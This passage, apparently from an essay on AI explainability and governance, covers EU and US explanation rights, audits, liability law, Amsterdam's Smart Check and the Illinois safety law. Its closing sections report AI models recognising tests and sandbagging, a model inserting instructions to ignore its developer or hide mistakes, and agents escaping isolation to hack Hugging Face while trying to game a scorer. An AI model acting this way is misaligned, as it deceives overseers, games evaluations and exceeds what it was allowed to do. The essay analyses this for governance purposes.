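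The second argument is more serious. The amended Article 111 contains a grace period for high-risk systems that are already in use before Chapter III applies. The Act then covers their operators "only if" the systems later undergo significant changes in design. Operators include deployers such as banks, and the exemption is from the whole regulation and not only from the postponed sections. SRD Rechtsanwälte take the relevant date for existing systems to be the new one, which for Annex III is December 2027. If that is right, every lending model now in use is exempt. Article 86 would have applied since August 2026 without giving anyone a right they could use, and a bank could avoid it after 2027 as well by leaving its model alone. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

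A court might reject this reading because it leaves the right with almost no effect for 16 months. It could point out that the sections of Chapter III apply from different dates, or that the recital on the grace period is mainly about sparing manufacturers new requirements and certification. Both points are reasonable, but the court would still have to account for the wording of Article 111.

Article 86 itself has probably applied since 2 August 2026, but a bank with an older system has a real argument that it is exempt. No court or regulator appears to have settled the matter. If the software made the decision alone, an applicant would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

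Even if an applicant does have the right to an explanation, she may not know that she can use it. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026), an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database, records a grace period for that duty. Article 13, which covers the information providers must give deployers, is also postponed. So until December 2027, a bank might have to give an applicant an explanation before the Act requires the bank to tell her that it used AI, or requires the system's seller to give the bank the information it needs to answer her.

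### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards.

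This duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so it avoids the EU's difficulties over how much a human was involved. It also requires little of lenders. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, and it lets lenders name a factor without saying how or why it counted against her. For example, a lender can cite "length of residence" without telling her whether another year at the same address would have been enough. The counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested would be more useful.

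The commentary also lets lenders choose between comparisons. A lender that uses a scoring system may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Or it may compare her with all applicants. Suppose a lender requires 45 points, and the applicant has 30:

| | Points for income | Points for low debt |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 30 | 15 |
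| Average of all applicants | 22 | 25 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, the rejected applicant is 10 points short on income and 5 on debt, so income is the main reason for her rejection. Compared with all applicants, she is 2 points short on income and 15 on debt, so debt is the main reason. The lender can lawfully give her either reason, so official policy permits the problem described in the section on computing explanations, where the explanation depends on the comparison group.

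The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In 2022 it said that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that lenders can't pick the closest reason on a sample form if the real reason isn't listed. The Bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But the circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute and the regulation, which make no exception for software that nobody understands, so the duty applies whether or not the Bureau keeps the circulars.

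### Scores that nobody could verify

The Houston school district used scores from secret software to help decide which teachers to keep. SAS, a private company, calculated each teacher's score from pupils' test results. When the teachers' union sued, its expert had only limited access to the software and could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check them.

In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' central claim go to trial. The US Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a protected job. The judge thought a teacher had no meaningful chance to challenge her dismissal if she couldn't check the score behind it, which might be wrong because of a typing error or a bug in the code. Correcting one teacher's score could also change others, because the software calculated them together.

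The judge did not order SAS to publish its software, but if the company kept it secret, the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. He also rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching for the district to use at all. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

The Houston judge focused on whether a teacher could verify her score. Complete data and code might have satisfied him, even if only a statistician could have followed them. The Court of Justice focused on whether CK could understand the explanation and did not guarantee that she could verify it. A person must be able to do both to contest a decision properly. She won't know what to object to if she can't follow the calculation, and she may object to the wrong thing if she can't check the explanation.

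### When the bank explains itself

In each of these cases, the organisation that has to give the explanation could also get into trouble because of it. An engineer who computes an explanation of her own model has good reason to want an accurate one, but a bank that expects a lawsuit would prefer one that gives the applicant no grounds to sue.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on this difference. When the two sides have opposing interests, the side that explains can choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison. Many of the resulting explanations are valid, and there is no single correct one to check them against. The bank can therefore blame the applicant's income and leave out her postcode without lying. A bank willing to deceive can also rig the model itself.

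Bordt and colleagues add that anyone with enough access to check the bank's explanation could examine the model directly and wouldn't need the explanation. This argument is convincing for a regulator, but an applicant may get only the bank's letter. For her, the practical question is how to give the bank less choice over which explanation it provides.

The law could let the bank choose which counterfactual to give and punish it for choosing dishonestly. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns et al., 2026) finds that dishonest choices are very difficult to detect, even for an auditor who knows the company's procedure. Valid counterfactuals for the same person already vary so much that a deliberately selected one doesn't stand out. The paper recommends standardised, reproducible procedures instead.

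A regulator could apply this to lending by fixing the comparison in advance. It might require banks to report, for every factor in the model, the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal by itself, or to say that no such change exists. The bank would then have to mention the postcode. The list could be long, and it would still miss cases where two factors matter only in combination, but the bank could no longer report only the most convenient one. An auditor could rerun the procedure to check the list.

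EU lawmakers seem to accept that companies' explanations need checking, at least those given to regulators. Under the EU's Omnibus, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies it directly supervises to give it access to their systems as well as explain them. It can fine them for misleading answers to its requests. If they don't give correct and complete explanations during an inspection, it can fine them up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they don't cover systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules, so a refused loan would normally be a matter for national authorities.

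An applicant has nothing comparable. If she suspects the bank's explanation is misleading, she has to persuade an authority or a court to investigate, and base her case on the explanation she distrusts.

### Have explanations helped the people who asked for them?

Some critics think the problem with explanations is political and that better procedures won't solve it. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that explanations leave citizens dependent on experts. The cases support this. The Vienna court needed an expert to tell it what CK should receive, and the Houston teachers needed one to find out that the scores couldn't be reproduced. An applicant who reads that her debts were too high can understand the sentence and still not know whether it's true.

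But people relied on experts in court long before AI, for example in disputes about medicine or building work, and the strength of Pamuk's objection depends on who the experts work for. The teachers had a union to hire one for them, and CK was lucky that a court appointed one. The objection would be very strong if applicants had to rely on the bank's data scientists. It is weaker where a regulator or a claimants' organisation can employ its own experts, and funding them seems a better use of public money than paying for clearer letters from banks.

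A study from the London School of Economics raises a different concern, that explanations can legitimise the systems they explain. Someone who receives a polite, comprehensible account of her score may argue about whether it was right and forget to ask whether anyone should have scored her at all. CK's case illustrates the danger, because the years of litigation were about how much the company had to reveal, and no court had to decide whether a person's address should affect her chances of getting a phone. The experiments in the previous section are consistent with this concern, since explanations usually increased people's trust in a system whether or not they improved decisions.

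Still, the demand for an explanation can discredit a system, particularly when nobody can meet it. The Houston school district stopped dismissing teachers on the basis of unverifiable scores, even though the judge had refused to condemn the scores themselves. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts. The court wasn't persuaded by Uber's claim that its staff had properly reviewed the decisions. The Apple Card complaints led the bank to raise both wives' credit limits.

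The claimants' gains were mostly procedural. CK won a clearer right, the teachers won protection from a certain kind of dismissal, and the drivers won an order for information. None of the rulings established that the system had been wrong about the person who complained. The teachers probably gained the most, because their case threatened to take away the district's power to act on scores it couldn't verify. A bank would have a similar incentive if it had to reconsider any refusal it couldn't explain in a way an independent expert could check.

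## Governing by tests, audits and liability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. Alex John London (2019) uses such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* to argue that when people understand causes poorly, checking that something works can matter more than explaining how. Regulators approve a drug mainly because patients who took it in trials did better than patients who didn't.

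A plausible explanation can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s many of them gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often came before sudden death. But in a large trial, patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Studying the explanation more closely would probably not have revealed this.

### How far a test result carries

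A drug trial is good evidence about future patients if its participants resemble them and the drug stays the same. Trials often fail the first condition, since many leave out pregnant women and very old people, but the drug does not change from year to year. A test of an AI system can fail both conditions, because the test cases may not resemble the cases the system handles in use, and the system may change after the test.

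Suppose diagnostic software detects 90% of the people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic, 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The software flags 270 of them and 70 healthy people, so 79% of its flags are right. A family doctor uses the same software on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the disease. It flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so 16% of its flags are right.

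Anyone who knows how common the disease is can correct for this. A system's reliance on some quirk of its test setting is much harder to correct for. The model that recognised wolves by the snow behind them would pass any test on similar winter photographs and fail on summer ones. Someone who knew the model relied on snow could predict that failure in advance, so why-information helps people judge where a test result will still hold.

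Updates cause a different problem, because a supplier can replace a hospital's software overnight and the old version's test results are weak evidence about the new one. Regulators can require companies to freeze a system or to test each new version. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical software seek advance approval for a plan that sets out future changes and the tests each change must pass. Alex John London would restrict machine learning systems to the specific tasks on which their accuracy has been verified. This restriction answers much of the objection for a tool that reads chest X-rays, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot, which people can ask to do almost anything.

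Tests are also a poor way to rule out rare failures. If a system makes no serious mistake in a set of independent test cases, a statistical rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence):

*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of test cases*

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a year would fail about 1,000 times a year. Even this estimate holds only if the test cases come from the same mix as the real ones.

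*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that can't be explained. This seems about right. The comparison with medicines supports governing a system by its results if the system has a narrow job and rarely changes, and if someone keeps measuring the results after approval.

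### Auditing the outcomes

Taylor's proposal to judge automated decisions by their outcomes depends on somebody measuring those outcomes reliably. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, describe an audit of this kind in three steps:

1. The auditor assembles a set of test cases, such as loan applications, and notes which group each applicant belongs to.
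2. She sends the cases to the company and collects its system's answers.
3. She compares the answers for the two groups, and also judges whether the answers are genuine.

An outside auditor testing a system for bias doesn't need its code or an explanation of any decision. She does need a way to submit cases and to know each applicant's sex or race. Companies often don't record this information, and privacy law may restrict its use. A draft Article 4a of the EU's AI Act would let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but it doesn't address outside auditors.

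The simplest measure of disparity is a subtraction:

*disparity = share of men approved − share of women approved*

Suppose the auditor submits 500 applications from men and 500 from women, and the bank approves 350 of the men and 300 of the women. The approval rates are 70% and 60%, a disparity of 10 percentage points. Because she has only a sample, the true disparity could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. If she had submitted 50 applications from each group and found the same rates, the range would be about −9 to 29 points, and she couldn't tell which sex the bank approved more often overall. Her conclusion also depends on the measure she uses. Under the four-fifths rule, this gap would not count as evidence of adverse impact, because the women's approval rate is about 86% of the men's, which is above the 80% threshold.

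A dishonest company can defeat such an audit by giving the auditor different answers from the ones it gives its customers. Regulators normally have to announce an audit in advance, so the company knows when to do this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two cases involving Meta. In one, researchers found discrepancies in data that the company had shared with scientists. In the other, they found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study.

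They propose that the auditor gather cases for which she already knows the right answer. Suppose she knows which of her 1,000 applicants deserve a loan, and the bank's real model gets 150 of them wrong. To hide the disparity, the bank approves another 50 women whom its model would have refused. If 40 of those refusals were correct and 10 were mistaken, the bank has added 40 errors and removed 10, so the auditor sees 180 errors instead of 150. If she knows that competent lenders get at most 170 wrong, she has reason to suspect that the answers aren't genuine.

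A clever bank would approve the women it had only narrowly refused. If, say, 30 of those refusals were correct and 20 were mistaken, the auditor would see 160 errors and suspect nothing.

The auditor also has to keep her cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always find answers that look both fair and genuine. She therefore can't catch a cheating company with a public dataset, however good the data are. In their model, the check also fails if men and women in her data deserve approval equally often, because the company can then make its answers look fair without making them look less accurate.

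Tests of the method used census data about employment in Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. A dishonest company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000 left the company unable to hide anything in only one of the four set-ups. The task there was to tell whether a person was smiling, and good models make few mistakes on it, so altered answers stand out. Predicting who will repay a loan is much harder, and the auditor may struggle to find correct answers for people whom lenders have refused.

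These results assume the worst case, in which the company receives all the test cases at once and knows they come from an auditor. An auditor who submits them one by one among ordinary applications is harder to fool, although the fictitious applicants would need credit histories that could pass a bank's checks. New York's regulator avoided much of the problem in the Apple Card inquiry by collecting decisions the bank had already made, so the bank could have cheated only by falsifying its own records.

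An honest company can also pass an audit in March and install a worse model in April. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that auditing needs to be continuous and note that companies often don't fix the problems auditors find.

### The same rule for everyone

A rejected applicant may suspect that the bank treated her differently from other people, perhaps because a manager overrode the model or because the bank quietly changed its rule. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors propose a way for the bank to prove that it applied one rule to everybody without publishing the rule. They call this property procedural regularity. For lending, it would work roughly as follows:

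1. Before it takes applications, the bank publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to its model, which is a string of characters computed from the model. It works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the model from the string, and if the bank later switches models, the string no longer matches.
2. The bank makes a similar commitment to each applicant's file.
3. With each decision, it issues a *zero-knowledge proof*. This shows mathematically that the sealed model, run on the sealed file, gives the result that the applicant received, and reveals nothing else about the model.
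4. The applicant, or someone acting for her, checks the proof with a standard program.
5. If there is a dispute, a court can order the bank to open the envelope, and can then examine whether the rule itself is lawful.

The same technique can cover decisions that involve chance. One of their examples is the US diversity visa lottery, which selects people at random for a chance to get a green card. In 2011 the State Department canceled the results because, through a programming error, most of the winners were people who had applied in the first two days. Applicants can't tell from a list of winners whether a draw was fair. But the government could commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a later public draw. Anyone could then verify that officials hadn't chosen the winners. A hospital that claimed to have drawn lots for kidneys,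 as in Babic and colleagues' example, could prove it the same way.

Cryptographic proof that a decision came from the model a company had committed to would also make outcome audits more reliable, because the company couldn't secretly use a different model for the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention research on such checks, but describe them as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted by companies. Producing a proof is manageable for a short scoring formula, but for a large neural network it takes far more computing than the decision itself.

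A proof of this kind explains a little about why the applicant got her result, since it shows that the result came only from the committed rule and her file. It doesn't show her which facts counted against her or whether the rule is any good. The algorithm that assigned exam grades in England could have passed this check, because the complaint was about the formula itself, not exceptions to it. If a rule contains a programming error, the proof guarantees only that the same error applies to everyone.

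### Paying for harm that nobody can explain

Someone who is hurt by a product and sues its manufacturer normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. With AI, this could require the victim to explain a system that its own developers can't explain. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), keeps the normal rule but adds ways around it. It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

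Imagine a man with diabetes who follows the insulin doses that an app recommends and ends up in hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, he can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The European Union's preamble to the directive says that this can include new documents, which the manufacturer has to compile from the evidence it holds. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand. Depending on what emerges, the court then has to presume some of what the man would otherwise have to prove:

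| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
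| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The last row matters most for black boxes. It applies when the claimant faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity". To show this, the claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make the case harder to prove. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology, and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system".

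However complex the app is, the man still has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. He could use evidence of how the app behaved, such as a log of doses well above what doctors recommend, or reports from other users whose blood sugar fell in the same way. The manufacturer can then rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the man entered his meals wrongly. "Likely" has no numerical definition, so national courts will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

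The directive also handles updates better than a single approval does. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

One defence could favour makers of opaque systems. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The defence should fail if an ordinary test would have exposed the problem. But if only examining the model's internals could have revealed it, and nobody yet knew how to do that, the victim may get no compensation. Member states can keep existing laws that remove this defence, and can introduce new ones for certain products.

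EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that enter the market after 8 December 2026. In May 2026 the EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left products launched on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one. The insulin app would stay under the old rules if it went on sale this autumn.

Grozdanovski (2024) defends the opposing view that a fair trial over harm from AI requires explainable AI. He has a point, since a presumption can settle who pays without anyone learning what happened. A victim may win compensation without finding out why the app nearly killed him, and a manufacturer whose app was safe may lose because it can't prove that. But the risk of losing such a case gives manufacturers a reason to find out how their own systems work, and they are in a much better position to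 do so than their customers. The presumption therefore mainly shifts the burden of finding why-information to manufacturers, rather than removing the need for it.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so it won't help someone who has only been refused a loan.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to detect welfare fraud with AI is a good test of what explainability adds, because the city chose an explainable model and also checked the model's outcomes. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on its assessments of real applications.

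Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which welfare applications to send for investigation. The city hoped that a model called Smart Check could do this more fairly and accurately, so that fewer people would be investigated unnecessarily. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the model gave each application a risk score using municipal records, including addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims. The city treated applications with high scores as worth investigating.

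Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each factor and adds them up. Anyone with access can plot how the score changes with a factor such as the number of addresses on file. The model used 15 factors. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid factors such as postcode that could stand in for ethnicity.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, then compared how often it wrongly flagged people from different groups. They found that it was biased against people from migrant backgrounds, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. They then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and in tests the revised model treated the groups much more equally.

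In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on roughly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The bias came back in a different form, with the model now wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city found the system neither fair nor effective and dropped it. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) also reports that biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot and led the city to scrap it.

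The reappearance of bias illustrates the weak point in the comparison with medicines. The developers had corrected the model using data on people the city had already chosen to investigate, who are not typical applicants. In the pilot, the model assessed new applications as they arrived, and the correction may not have suited this different group. Small numbers could also be part of the reason, because the pilot included only a limited number of women whom the model wrongly flagged.

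Explainability seems to have contributed little to finding either bias. Suppose the model adds ten points to the score of anyone with more than three past addresses, and 30% of one group but 10% of another have that many. A chart would show the ten points but not the percentages, because those are facts about Amsterdam's residents and not about the model. Nor could a chart show how many of the people the model flagged had done nothing wrong, which the city could learn only by investigating them. Correcting the first bias didn't require an explanation either, since developers can reweight the training cases for a black box in the same way.

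An explainable model could also help developers find the factors that raised women's scores, once tests had revealed a bias against women, and help a caseworker tell an applicant which facts had led to an investigation. But outsiders could scrutinise Smart Check mainly because the city shared the model and the data. If Amsterdam had shared a black box and the same data, reporters could have run the same comparisons between groups.

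Explainability was not enough to make the system fair, and the city probably didn't need it to find out that the system was unfair. The city needed to know applicants' sex and nationality, test the system on real applications, and be willing to stop a project it had worked on since 2021, even after its first correction had succeeded.

Some of the opposition had little to do with measured bias. Paul de Koning, a consultant who worked on Smart Check, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it endangered welfare recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix, even one that made it flag every group equally. The Max Planck Society describes research in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic opposition to it.

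### What auditors must verify in Illinois

Unlike Smart Check, which had one task and 15 inputs, the most capable general-purpose models have many tasks and no fixed list of inputs. Lawmakers have started to govern the developers of these models through audits. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to enact a law imposing safety and transparency duties on large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that this law goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an independent audit every year.

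The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes this duty on developers that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. From 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework that describes how it assesses such risks, at what thresholds a model counts as dangerous, and what it does about them. The auditor has to check whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include:

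- publishing a framework that covers all the required topics, and following it
- releasing a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and their results
- sending the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally
- making no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how it manages them

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The developer pays for the audit, but it can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require her to read them on its premises and can restrict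 her notes. The developer must then publish her report, with redactions.

The Act doesn't explicitly require auditors to test a model or to find out why it behaves as it does. The audit report has to include "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", but this refers to deviations by the company. The law firm Akerman compares the Act to federal securities law because the Act requires disclosure and doesn't authorise Illinois to decide which models are good or bad.

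This is closer to procedural checking than to outcome auditing. Suppose a framework says that the developer will ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and restrict any model that answers more than half correctly. An auditor can verify that staff asked the questions, recorded the score honestly and restricted the model if required, and she can recommend better procedures for complying with the framework. But the developer can pass the audit even if the 200 questions are a poor measure of danger, or if the model recognised the test and deliberately scored low.

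The audits could still be very useful. A developer under commercial pressure might skip its own safety tests or release a model before finishing them, and an outsider with access to internal records is well placed to find out. The penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Publishing a critical report may therefore deter developers more than the fines do.

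Another part of the Act does depend on why-information. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. One type of incident is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model logs a safety check that it didn't run, the developer can establish from its records that the entry is false. But to decide whether the model was deceiving anyone or had made a mistake, the developer would have to find out why it wrote the entry.

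## Where governance needs to know why

The Illinois law can require people to decide whether a false log entry was deceptive, and they need why-information to do that. People need why-information more often to predict how a system will behave, test it or repair it, and the best arguments that governance can't do without it come from these tasks. Some of these arguments prove more than others. Sometimes one narrow causal fact is enough, and sometimes wider testing, monitoring or limits on a system's use make even that fact unnecessary.

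### Conditions nobody tested

A test shows how a system behaved under particular conditions. Anyone who expects the same behaviour under other conditions is assuming that its causes will still be present.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model it had trained to work on tasks for a long time. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), the model failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not caught. Persistence helps such a model solve hard problems, but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted.

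Suppose a model completes 3,000 one-hour tasks without a serious failure. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, it could still fail at 1 in 1,000 such tasks. If every hour carries that same risk, the chance of failure on a 72-hour task is

*1 − 0.999⁷² ≈ 7%*

But if the model fails mainly by misreading its instructions at the start, the chance of failure on a long task may stay near 1 in 1,000. If it fails mainly after a day without progress, the chance could be far above 7%. All three possibilities fit the same perfect test record, and choosing among them requires knowing something about why the model fails.

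This doesn't require much explanation, though. A tester could give the model impossible tasks and see whether it misbehaves more often when stuck, without explaining anything else about it. OpenAI relied partly on wider testing. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole runs and then restored limited access. A company could also cap every run at one hour, so that the tests cover everything the model is allowed to do. The company would then not need to answer the causal question, but the model could no longer do the long tasks it was built for.

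Testers can't try every combination of task length, tools and other agents, so even wider testing depends on guessing which conditions matter. The argument therefore holds for anyone who wants to use a general-purpose model well beyond the conditions of its tests. They need to know which conditions change the model's behaviour, but that is much less than an explanation of the model.

### Models that recognise a test

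More testing won't help if a model behaves well *because* it is in a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this in two older OpenAI models. They trained the models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. They ran 26 evaluations before and after the training, and recorded how often the models' chains of thought mentioned that the situation might be a test.

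| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of a test before | Mentions of a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The training looks very successful, but the models also became more likely to mention a test. The researchers intervened on the chains of thought and found that recognising a test made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

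The table gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement test recognition could explain. Suppose o3 would have acted covertly in every case where it mentioned a test if it hadn't recognised the test. Its rate of covert action after training would then be 4.9% (0.4 + 4.5), still well below the 13.0% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, against 8.7% before. So the recognition the models wrote down can't account for the whole improvement. They may also have recognised tests without writing it down, since chains of thought often leave out what influenced an answer, and the calculation doesn't cover those cases.

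Again, the useful fact is narrow. It is whether recognising a test changes what this model does. Researchers can find out by removing the recognition and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. In this case, more tests of the same kind can't replace knowing this, because the model may recognise those too. More realistic tests would help, as would monitoring the model in real use, although monitoring may reveal a problem only after the harm.

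In 2024, Anthropic sketched a harder version of the problem, in which a developer can't rule out that its model is able to underperform on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities. The model could then score low because it lacks the ability or because it underperformed deliberately, and the developer can rely on the score only if other evidence rules out the second. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to provide the strongest argument for needing to know why a model behaves as it does, because it undermines the tests that could otherwise substitute for that knowledge.

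### Repairs that leave the cause in place

When an engineer stops a fault from appearing in the cases she knows about, she may have removed its cause or only one of its symptoms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if they keep patching the latest problem.

In September 2026 OpenAI published reports on six kinds of misbehaviour, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose such cases. The reports show that the knowledge needed to deal with misbehaviour varies widely. In one case, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, agents (language models that work through tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) were working together on a spreadsheet. They uploaded it to a public website because they couldn't open one another's files. OpenAI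 traced this partly to a faulty file set-up, which it fixed without having to explain the model itself.

In another case, a model from the Astra family wrote summaries of its work so it could continue a long task later. In 27 of them, it inserted instructions unrelated to the task, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found no obvious way this would have earned the model a reward in training. The company can filter out such instructions, but without knowing the cause, it can't tell what else that cause might produce.

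A falling rate of detected misconduct doesn't prove that models are behaving better, either. During training, OpenAI's monitoring found GPT-5.6 Sol telling its later self to hide mistakes or other misconduct in 2.15% of the summaries checked, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. That is encouraging, but Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the decline could be due to the monitors missing more cases.

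A filter and continued monitoring may well be enough for minor faults. But if a fault could do serious damage the first time it reappears, developers need to know at least one cause they can remove, and then to check that removing it prevents the fault in new conditions.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents ran under reduced safeguards and that most of the activity came from an internal research model.

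Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did not pay for the assessment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They had unusually rich evidence:

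- a copy of the message board, with roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files
- about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did, including their unedited chains of thought
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

The investigators tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, and from this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But they could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They therefore couldn't change one condition and see whether the agents still attacked, the way an auditor can test a suspect lending model by changing one fact and running it again. They had to infer motives from what the agents had written. "Motive" here means the aim given in an agent's reasoning for its actions, whether or not software can literally want anything.

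Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the expected answers. However, they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly.

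The agents were apparently mistaken. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Nobody could have learned this from a list of the systems the agents entered.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they think these two motives were often hard to separate.

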